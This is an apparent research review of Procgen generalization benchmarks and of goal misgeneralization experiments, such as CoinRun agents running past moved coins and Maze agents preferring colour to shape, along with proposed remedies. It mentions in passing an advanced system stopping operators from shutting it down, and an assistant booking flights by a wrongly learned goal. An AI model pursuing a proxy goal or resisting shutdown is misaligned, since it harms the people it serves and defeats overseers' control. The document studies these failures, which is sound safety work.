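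*PlayTrain* (2026) uses JavaScript versions of all 16 games and compares PPO with the IMPALA training algorithm after 100 million steps. It reports returns on eight held-out levels per game, which is a very small sample for games where the return is either 0 or 10. If an agent can solve half of all levels, the choice of eight levels alone gives its average return a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Comparisons between agents on the same eight levels are more reliable than the scores themselves.

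Old baselines remain common too. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, from 2026, compares its value-based agent only with the PPO scores published with Procgen in 2019. It follows the easy-mode protocol and reports the mean, median and interquartile mean, as Agarwal and colleagues had advised. It does not report a generalization gap. On new levels, the agent had a mean normalized score of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for PPO, and an interquartile mean of 0.39, compared with 0.27.

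This is a clear improvement over PPO. But PPG, released in 2020, had scored 0.45 and 0.49 in two earlier comparisons with the same number of levels and steps, and IDAAC had scored 0.50 in its creators' tests. Because PPO is the only baseline, readers can't tell that the new method probably scores lower on average than several older ones.

The narrow comparison also hides the paper's most interesting result, the agent's large gains in two games. It averaged 16.0 on new levels of Dodgeball, where PPO gets 2.2 and even DDCPG had reached only 9.0, and 18.1 in BigFish, where PPO gets 3.0. These two games account for roughly the whole increase in the mean, while gains and losses in the other 14 cancel out. The agent did much worse than PPO in CoinRun (6.0 against 8.8) and Chaser (1.9 against 5.5).

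Other papers run their own PPO baseline, which at least keeps the code and evaluation the same. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* to test a change to the value function, or critic. They are concerned that one critic has to estimate values for both easy and hard levels that look alike. In their simplest example, two actions earn rewards of 1 and 0.9 in an easy level and 0.2 and 0 in a hard one. A critic that can't distinguish the levels estimates a value of about 0.6 for both. The worse action in the easy level then gets an advantage of +0.3, while the better action in the hard level gets −0.4. To fix this, they give the level's identity to the critic but not to the policy.

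They trained on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps, with ten runs, and tested on 600 unseen levels. The best version raised the average return to 140.8% of their own PPO baseline. Some gains were large in absolute terms, such as BossFight's rise from 4.44 to 8.97 and StarPilot's from 7.96 to 13.10.

Other parts of that average are hard to interpret because the baseline scores are so low. In Heist, PPO averaged 0.24 and the best version 0.20. A trained blind agent gets 3.5 in easy mode and 2 in hard mode, so neither difficulty setting explains scores this low. Greedy evaluation is the most likely explanation, since it cut Heist scores to between 0.45 and 0.92 in Keshari's experiments, but other differences in the code could also be responsible. In Miner, the new critic raised the return from 0.53 to 0.80. That counts as a gain of about 50% in the average, but both scores are below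 the 1.17 that Keshari measured for random play on easy levels.

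## Experiments with moved rewards: goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, Maze and Heist

The coin in CoinRun is always at the far right, so only a test that moves the coin can reveal that an agent ignores it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first posted in 2021, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) altered three Procgen games to create such tests.

In each altered game, a simpler proxy goal coincides with the rewarded goal during training but differs from it at test time. The team looked for agents that remained skilful on the test levels but pursued the proxy. This failure, called goal misgeneralization, differs from the more familiar kind, in which an agent stops acting sensibly at all.

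| Game | Rewarded goal | Training levels | Test levels | Apparent proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere reachable | Move right |
| Maze, moved cheese | Reach the cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the upper right corner |
| Maze, two objects | Reach a yellow diagonal line | Line anywhere | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Go to the yellow object |
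| Keys and Chests (altered Heist) | Open chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collect keys |

Unless they specified otherwise, Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 hard-mode levels, 200 times the usual number, using an IMPALA network without memory. Since 10,000 levels had been enough to close the generalization gap even in demanding games, these agents are unlikely to have failed because they memorized individual levels.

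### Running past the coin

On the training levels, the CoinRun agents reliably reached the coin. When the coin wasn't at the end of the level, they generally ignored it and carried on to the end, avoiding enemies and obstacles as competently as before. In Maze, agents trained with the cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, because the coin is often in its path. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even the agents trained only with coins at the end of the level missed the moved coin less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

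Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* with a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory. They averaged over ten training runs and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. Their agents also ran to the end of the level, and scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or invisible. The failure is therefore not limited to PPO or to agents that see only the current frame.

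### Colour or shape

In the Maze version with two objects, position can't serve as a proxy for the goal because the yellow line is in a random place in every training level. At test time the agent has to choose between a yellow gem, which has the right colour, and a red line, which has the right shape. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

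These agents may sometimes choose the gem because they can't see the line, rather than because they care more about colour than shape. Procgen draws each scene at 512 × 512 pixels and then shrinks it to 64 × 64 for the agent. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that, in a sample of 100 levels, this shrinking made the line disappear completely about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time.

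Researchers built a simpler version of Maze, with 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends and objects that stay visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, which reproduces the original result. But several agents had no preference, and when a green line replaced the red one, many chose the line over the gem. Nearly all of these agents could still reach objects competently.

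The way computers store colour seems to explain this. The agent receives separate red, green and blue images, and yellow appears in both the red and the green one, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either channel. If it relies on green, a red line is hard to see and the yellow gem stands out, and the same happens with a green line if it relies on red. During training, only the background textures favour one channel over the other, because they are not evenly spread across the colours.

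To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds. These agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one. That preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they favoured the yellow gem over the red line, which supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. Agents trained to find a red line on black contradicted the explanation. They had only one channel to use, so they should have gone by shape, but about half of them preferred a red gem to a yellow line, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek couldn't explain why.

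In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite preference, with shape generally mattering more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of various shapes and colours in their own 8 × 8 mazes instead of Procgen's, then let each agent choose between two objects in 276 different pairings. One likely reason for the difference is that their images were 128 × 128 pixels, so an object could be up to 16 pixels across. In Procgen's largest mazes, an object occupies between one and four pixels, too few to show much of a shape.

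Brown and Young also trained most of their agents in two stages, with a different goal in each. Preferences from the first stage survived 3 million steps of training on the second goal, even preferences for features that the second goal lacked. If this also happens in the altered Procgen games, retraining an agent with a corrected goal may not remove the old one.

### Collecting surplus keys

Keys and Chests is a maze in which agents are rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Every key is useful when there are twice as many chests as keys, but half the keys are useless when the ratio is reversed. Even then, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent got distracted by the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them.

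Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easier goal to learn because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests. This case is less clear-cut than CoinRun, where the agent learned to disregard a coin that was in plain view throughout training. The Heist agents did open chests, and had never had much reason to leave a key behind. Collecting surplus keys also does not reduce undiscounted return if the agent eventually opens all the chests. The much lower return on the test levels presumably comes from episodes in which it left some unopened.

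### Moving the reward in some of the training levels

Moving the coin during training too is an obvious remedy, and Langosco and colleagues tested it by training a series of CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further.

This result is striking because, when the coin is moved in 2% of levels, ignoring its new position lowers the average return by at most 0.2 points out of 10. But 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, and the agent could lose the entire reward in each one.

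Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. They found that placing it at random within the last 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to collect coins anywhere in the level. They chose positions in steps of 10% of the level's length, so the coin was probably short of the end in about two thirds of the training levels. Their remedy therefore differs from that of Langosco's team, which moved the coin a long way in a few levels.

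Goal misgeneralization was more persistent in Maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines what can happen when few training levels distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, the two goals call for different behavior in a fraction α of training levels, and training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average return. If α ≤ ε, an agent that always pursues the proxy can count as fully trained, because its average return is at most α below the best possible. The paper's theorem shows that this outcome is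 possible, but doesn't establish how likely it is.

They tested it in grid-world games modelled on the altered Maze and on Keys and Chests, but simpler than the Procgen originals. In the Maze-based game, ordinary training failed until about 10% of levels had the cheese away from the corner. The threshold was also about 10% in the keys game, but only 1% in a game where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. So the 2% that worked in CoinRun can't be assumed to work in other games.

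Their alternative is to train on the levels where the agent does worst compared with what was possible. They measure this by the agent's regret in a level θ:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where V is the expected return. An agent that always goes to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't. An algorithm that picks high-regret levels will therefore keep presenting the rare levels that separate the two goals, without anyone having to know what the proxy is. One of the methods tested was a variant of PLR. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the levels it replays.

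In the cheese game, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of levels separated the goals. The best possible return is normally unknown, so the practical methods estimate it from the highest return the agent has got in that level. This estimate is misleading if the agent has never played the level well. In the keys game, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. When the team calculated the true maximum instead, ACCEL succeeded in all three games at every share of goal-separating levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

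Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the level generator can produce levels that separate the goals, and that the reward is correct in them. Their version of ACCEL couldn't create such levels by editing, so it still failed when the training distribution contained none.

### What the value function responds to

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the coin affected the agents' value function. They compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

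They also mapped which pixels affected the estimate most. The maps highlighted the wall at the end of the level at least as much as the coin, but they sometimes highlighted the coin too, so the researchers couldn't rule out that it mattered a little.

To test whether the agents had learned to reach the wall or just to move right, the team made the end wall permeable. In all 114 trials where an agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. In a typical episode, the value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the policy moved the agent past that point and the estimate fell.

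Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy and value function had learned different proxies, and that an agent could therefore misgeneralize even if its value function were correct. The mismatch is less surprising given that the trained policy doesn't use the value function, which PPO needs only during training, and that neither was trained on what lies beyond the wall. Still, because the two share most of a network, the experiment shows that similar features can lead to quite different extrapolations.

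### Guessing the reward from unlabelled levels

Adding moved coins to the training levels requires the true reward in those levels. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct a *CoinRun* agent using only images from the test levels, without rewards.

ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) starts with an agent trained in the usual way. The agent then explores 50 test levels, mainly by moving right, and records the first 50 steps of each. ACE compares these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produces two candidate reward functions. Both fit the training data, but they differ on the new levels. In this case, one amounted to a reward for reaching the right-hand end and the other to a reward for getting the coin.

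The team tried two ways of using the guesses. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two. For the other agent, a person looked at an image typical of each guess and picked the right one, and the agent then trained for 100,000 steps on test levels with that guess as its reward. These are the results on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
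| Simple program that always goes right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with one human choice | 71.70% |

In one level, the ACE agent went back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. This is good evidence that the ACE agent was pursuing the coin.

The claim in the paper's full title, that it solves goal misgeneralization, is too strong. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and without a score for an agent trained on the true reward in such levels, it's hard to tell how many of those misses were avoidable. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agents had practised on the test distribution, which may explain some of the improvement. Because the algorithm is proprietary, other researchers can't easily check the crucial step of generating the two guesses. The method also relied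 on a human to specify the goal by choosing between those guesses, although this choice supplied only one bit of information.

### Asking for help

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) left the misgeneralizing agent unchanged and added an expert, a second PPO agent trained on levels with moved coins. The expert chose the next action whenever the first agent was uncertain, for example because its most likely action had a low probability.

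Asking an expert for help always improved on playing without help. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view. The team then used an anomaly detector to decide when to ask, based either on the screen or on the agent's internal features. The version that used internal features did best, but asking at random moments worked about equally well. Random requests probably help because some come early, while the expert can still steer the agent to the coin.

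To learn what a good strategy looks like, the team trained controllers directly on the test levels to decide at each step which of the two agents should act. One controller, given the screen as input, called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. Another, given only the first agent's internal features, called the expert in 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. It seemed to call the expert near ledges, where the coin often was.

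Trinh and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. That would fit the value function's insensitivity to the coin and would explain why methods that monitor the agent's own uncertainty react so late. But the evidence is indirect, because the features could represent the coin without the controller using that information. Training a simple classifier to detect the coin from the features would be a better test. ACE avoids the problem by working from the images.

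### Telling goal-seeking from reflexes

Calling these failures goal misgeneralization implies that the agents were pursuing some goal. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test for this, based on earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. One is that an "agent" produced it while trying to maximize some reward function R. The other is that a "device" produced it by following a fixed policy d:

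$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau|R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau|d)\,\eta(d)$$

where η(R) and η(d) are the prior probabilities of each reward function and each device. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and, on average, its test trajectories are more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

They calculated this for a 20 × 20 gridworld, where each possible goal is to reach a particular square. A device sees only what kind of square is in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal) and has a fixed response to each kind. Both explanations allow for some random moves. The team scripted four kinds of behaviour. In the table, a smaller number in the first two columns means a better fit:

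| Behaviour | −log p (agent) | −log p (device) | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets the route it memorized | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test works as intended here. It classifies going to the old position as goal-seeking and the random wandering as a device.

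But these were scripted trajectories in a tiny world, and nobody applied the calculation to the Procgen agents. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that useful priors over goals are hard to define. The priors matter a great deal. For example, a system might walk straight to the right-hand edge of the grid. A quarter of all devices respond to an empty square by moving right, so they predict this walk well. At most about one in twenty possible goals predicts it well, because the goal would have to be on that edge. The test would probably classify the system as a device, although "move right" is the proxy goal attributed to the CoinRun agents. Those agents also dodge enemies and jump over chasms, which is harder to explain as a simple reflex, but the formal test hasn't settled whether they are devices.

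*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) later introduced a measure that gives a score for a specific goal instead of a verdict. The score measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues the goal, with whatever degree of competence fits best, than by assuming that it acts at random. A mouse that can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that picks at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, since its behaviour depends on the cheese just as much. In principle, one could use the score to compare "get the coin" with "reach the right-hand end" as descriptions of a CoinRun agent, but MacDermott and colleagues have so far demonstrated it only in small experiments.

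Unlike Langosco's definition, Shah and colleagues' also requires that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal on the test levels, meaning that a little further training would get it to do so. ACE gives some evidence of this for CoinRun, as its agent began to pursue the coin after 100,000 further steps, 0.05% of the original training.

The other half of the definition, low test reward, is also vague. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that Langosco and colleagues formally defined goal-directedness but not low reward. In Armstrong's test the standard agent got the coin in 59% of levels, which doesn't sound especially low. It looks like a failure only when compared with a baseline, such as the 55.5% scored by a program that just goes right, or the score of an agent that can't see the coin.

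## What held-out levels and moved rewards each reveal

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels, so the agents that ran past the moved coin would very likely have passed Procgen's usual test on held-out levels. Held-out levels and moved rewards expose different mistakes, and an agent can make either one without the other.

### One policy under both tests

Suppose a CoinRun policy has learned only to run right while avoiding hazards, and it reaches the end of 95% of its training levels. The coin is at the end of every training and held-out level, so the policy's average training return is 9.5. If its jumping and dodging work as well on new layouts, it also scores 9.5 on the held-out levels, and its generalization gap is zero.

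When the coin is in a random place that the player can reach, the policy gets it only if it happens to be in the way. The standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested got the coin in 59% of such levels, so a return of about 5.9 is realistic. A policy with the same skills that went for the coin would score about 9.5 on all three sets of levels. Testing on more held-out levels would not distinguish the two policies, because their scores differ only when the coin is moved.

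Definitions from Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the point more general. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy can be perfect at the proxy goal and still fall short on the true one. In a "non-distinguishing" level, any policy that is perfect at the proxy goal is also perfect at the true goal. Suppose distinguishing levels make up a fraction α of the training levels and β of the test levels, and that pursuing the proxy costs an agent L points on average in each of them. The proxy then adds

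$$(\beta - \alpha)\,L$$

to the generalization gap. Held-out levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so β is about equal to α and the proxy adds almost nothing, however large L is. In ordinary CoinRun both fractions are zero. But the gap would be just as uninformative if the generator moved the coin in 10% of levels, because an agent that ignored the coin would lose as much in training as in testing. In the moved-coin test, α is 0 and β is close to 1, so nearly the whole cost shows up. In the example it is 3.6 points.

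Testing on held-out levels is a good way to expose an agent's reliance on coincidences in the training sample, such as black backgrounds marking the shorter Ninja levels. Moving the reward exposes reliance on something that is true of every level the generator makes but isn't part of the intended task.

A moved-coin score is hard to interpret without an ordinary held-out score for comparison. An agent trained on 200 levels could miss a moved coin because it ignores coins, or because it dies at an unfamiliar chasm on the way. Langosco's team separately measured how often agents died or got stuck on levels like the training ones, and how often agents reached the end without the coin when it had moved.

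For an agent trained on the usual 200 levels, one could report its return on the training levels, on held-out levels, and on the same held-out levels with the coin moved. A drop between training and held-out levels would be ordinary overfitting, and a further drop when the coin moves would mostly come from the agent relying on the coin's usual position. Some moved coins are also harder to reach, so the comparison needs an estimate of the highest achievable return. Abdel Sadek's team used agents trained entirely on distinguishing levels to estimate this, because some of their test levels were unsolvable.

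For agents that play their training levels well, there are four combinations:

| | Right goal | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Small gap** | Gets the coin in new levels, wherever it is. Agents trained with some moved coins come closest. | Reaches the end of new levels reliably but runs past a moved coin, like the standard agents in the moved-coin experiments. |
| **Large gap** | Heads for the coin wherever it is, but often dies on unfamiliar layouts. This is a hypothetical case. | Often dies on unfamiliar layouts and would ignore a moved coin anyway. Agents trained on 100 ordinary levels may be like this. |

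The bottom right cell is doubtful. Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization requires training levels varied enough to produce robust skills, since agents otherwise tend to memorize simple sequences of actions. It is hard to say that such an agent has any goal. If this is right, closing the generalization gap can turn an agent with no clear goal into one that competently pursues the wrong one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a warning from Ngo and others (2024) that making an agent's capabilities more robust without correcting its goal could make outcomes worse.

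### Two kinds of diversity

Researchers in both areas recommend more diverse training levels, but they often mean different things by "diverse". In the experiments on the generalization gap, diversity usually means more levels from one generator, such as 10,000 instead of 200. In the moved-reward experiments, it means levels that break a particular correlation, such as the one between the coin and the right-hand wall. Langosco and colleagues point out that their agents failed despite plenty of Procgen's usual diversity, and that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

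Kirk and colleagues treat the training levels as points in a space whose axes are the things that can vary, and distinguish the density of the points from the shape they cover. Adding ordinary CoinRun levels makes the set denser but never adds a point where the coin is away from the wall. Moving the coin in 2% of levels changes the shape, which greatly reduced the failure even with the same total number of levels.

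The number of levels probably still matters, since 2% of the usual 200 is only four, and an agent could memorize four exceptions and run to the right everywhere else. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would take little compute.

Shah and colleagues give an example from outside Procgen, a grid-world in which an agent gains reward by collecting apples, loses it when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around. When it played for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this, because those episodes included stretches without monsters. Adding more 25-step episodes would presumably have helped much less, no matter how many were added.

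The drawback is that designers have to know which correlation to break. Shah's team consider this a core difficulty because every training environment has features that never change, and designers can't anticipate all the ones that will matter.

Abdel Sadek's team found that ACCEL could prevent the failure even when the original distribution had no levels that distinguished the goals, provided that its edits could create them. A person still had to write an editor that could make such levels.

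### Would Procgen's remedies help with a moved coin?

There seem to be no published tests of RAD, DrAC, PPG or IDAAC on levels with moved coins, so most of what follows is inferred from how the methods work. Researchers have tested both ACE and the expert help that Trinh and colleagues studied on such levels, but neither fits the standard protocol, which allows no learning from the test levels and no outside help.

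Random cropping shifts the coin and the wall together, so the coin is still next to the wall and running right is still the best action. A crop can also remove the coin from the image, as can cutout when its patch covers the coin. DrAC's penalty then pushes the policy to act the same way with and without the coin, as an agent that ignores the coin already does. This does not reduce the agent's reward in ordinary CoinRun, where it should keep going right in either case. These augmentations therefore probably leave the proxy goal of running right intact, and might even strengthen it.

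Flipping the image puts the coin on the left, but RAD and DrAC don't mirror the actions, so the agent would learn to move right, away from the coin it sees. Mirroring the actions too would break the link between the coin and the right-hand side, but the coin would still be at the end of the level.

Colour changes don't move the coin either. They helped in Laskin and colleagues' CoinRun test with unfamiliar artwork, but an agent could still do well there by running right. They could matter more in the Maze experiment, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chooses between a yellow gem and a red line. If the training lines appeared in random colours, the agent could no longer find its goal by colour and would have to use shape, so it would probably choose the red line. This is the only case here where an augmentation breaks the correlation behind the proxy goal, and it is an improvement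 only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects.

PPG trains the policy's features to predict value. In ordinary CoinRun, a network can predict value well from the agent's distance to the end wall, and the value function that Langosco's team examined seemed to do this. There is no obvious reason why PPG's extra value training would change that.

The effect of IDAAC is harder to predict. It penalizes features that reveal how far through an episode the agent is, which in CoinRun is closely related to how far right the agent has moved. The penalty might weaken a proxy goal such as "get to the end wall", because the agent has to recognize the wall to pursue it, but "move right" requires no information about progress. The penalty also discourages the network from representing the coin, which appears on the screen only near the end of a training level and so indicates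 the time about as well as the wall does. IDAAC therefore seems more likely to strengthen the tendency to run right than to remove it, though the weight on the penalty is so small that it may do neither.

Exploring more during training wouldn't help, because the coin is always at the end of the level. On new levels, ExpGen explores only when its reward-seeking agents disagree, which they won't do if they all run right. As a general remedy, Shah and colleagues similarly suggest keeping many functions that fit the training data and deferring to a human when they conflict. This works only if some of the functions pursue the intended goal, as one of ACE's two guesses did.

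PLR is the exception. Abdel Sadek's team found direct evidence that a regret-based variant can reduce goal misgeneralization. But ordinary CoinRun has no levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, so the variant has none to replay.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that another kind of invariance training might help, in which a model learns predictors that hold across several training environments. In CoinRun, these environments would have to differ in how often the coin is at the end of the level. Otherwise, the wall predicts the reward as reliably as the coin does.

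### A distinct failure, or ordinary shortcut learning?

Langosco's and Shah's teams both regard goal misgeneralization as one type of generalization failure under distribution shift, a change in conditions between training and use. The dispute is over whether it should be a separate category.

The main argument for distinguishing the two kinds of failure is that they can differ in harm. An agent that loses its skills in new conditions may cause accidents, but one that keeps them can use them to reach very bad outcomes. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a 3D world that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view vertically, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. Doing nothing or acting at random usually earns a reward of 0 or 1 in this world. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong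 order, the agent skilfully followed it and built up a large negative score, even though it could observe its past rewards.

The CoinRun experiments don't show this extra harm. An agent that ignores the coin still gets it in more than half of levels, while Keshari's random policy got it in only about a third of ordinary easy levels. The experiments are good evidence that goal misgeneralization happens, but not that it is worse than incompetence. Langosco and colleagues raise more alarming possibilities, such as an advanced system that stops its operators from shutting it down, but these are extrapolations to much more capable agents.

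Langosco's team also argue that the failure has distinct causes. In reinforcement learning, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding what earns reward. An agent can get one right and the other wrong. The two are harder to separate in an image classifier, which has no environment to act in.

The argument against a separate category is that existing concepts already cover these cases. In shortcut learning, a network relies on a feature that works in the training data but not elsewhere. Underspecification means that several solutions fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine which one the network learns. Both concepts describe the CoinRun agents. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that their CoinRun and Maze experiments are underspecified, and that failure is unavoidable there if the algorithm's inductive biases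 don't match the intended behaviour. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard agents to cope when some feature of the environment takes a value entirely unseen in training, and a coin in the middle of a level is such a case.

Shah and colleagues' examples of goal misgeneralization include a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, and one that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if there was a ruler beside it. The team lists "detect snow" and "detect rulers" as the misgeneralized goals. If these count, so does a lot of ordinary shortcut learning. Their definition depends on behaviour and doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally, so it does little to exclude such cases.

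Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish shortcuts in the reward function an agent seems to pursue from shortcuts only in its policy. The distinction is clear in theory, but nobody has settled whether a CoinRun agent runs right because that is its goal or only out of habit.

Both descriptions can be true of the same system. In a toy example from Shah's team, an assistant learns to book flights by finding weights for cost, number of stops and flying at night that explain a customer's past choices. The customer's real weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant learns from two choices, and she took a non-stop flight in both, which weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain equally well. An assistant with those weights then books her an expensive night flight. Underspecification allowed the assistant to learn an explicit wrong goal, which it pursues without error.

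The category therefore seems more useful for describing a failure's consequences than its causes. The older concepts may be enough to prevent the failure. Including levels that broke the correlation worked in CoinRun, and the obvious fix for the wolf classifier is to include some wolves without snow. Knowing whether the agent is still competent helps in judging how much a failure matters.

It is also unclear how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce it. They suggest changing features that stayed fixed in training and counting how often this reveals a wrong goal. Procgen would be a reasonable place to try that, since it has 16 games and researchers have already modified several of them.

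### Contact between the two communities

Some generalization researchers considered safety early on. In their impact statement, Laskin and colleagues warn that if someone specifies a harmful reward, "the more powerful the RL, the worse the outcome". They call for complementary research on safety, and cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and an essay by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell. Their warning is about a badly chosen reward, whereas in the moved-coin experiments the agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward.

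The paper by Langosco and colleagues came out of AI Safety Camp, which brought the authors together and helped fund them. One of them, Lee Sharkey, suggested using Procgen. They built on an existing codebase for training Procgen agents and thanked Robert Kirk, the lead author of the generalization survey, for feedback on drafts. Open Philanthropy helped fund both this paper and RAD.

The survey by Kirk and colleagues doesn't cite the moved-reward experiments by Langosco's or Shah's teams, although its journal version appeared two years after Langosco's paper was first posted. Kirk and colleagues do call for more work on varying the reward function, but mainly for agents that receive some description of a new goal, whereas in a moved-coin test the goal stays the same. One survey is weak evidence about how often later generalization papers cite this work or test for wrong goals. But the standard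 protocol doesn't include a test for wrong goals, so researchers who only follow it won't find out whether their agents have learned one.

The two lines of research overlap more clearly in their methods. PLR was developed to improve returns on new Procgen levels, and five years later Abdel Sadek's team used its successors against goal misgeneralization. One member of the team, Michael Dennis, had earlier helped develop regret-based level design, and another, David Krueger, had co-written Langosco's paper. The team also thanks Kirk and Langosco for discussions.
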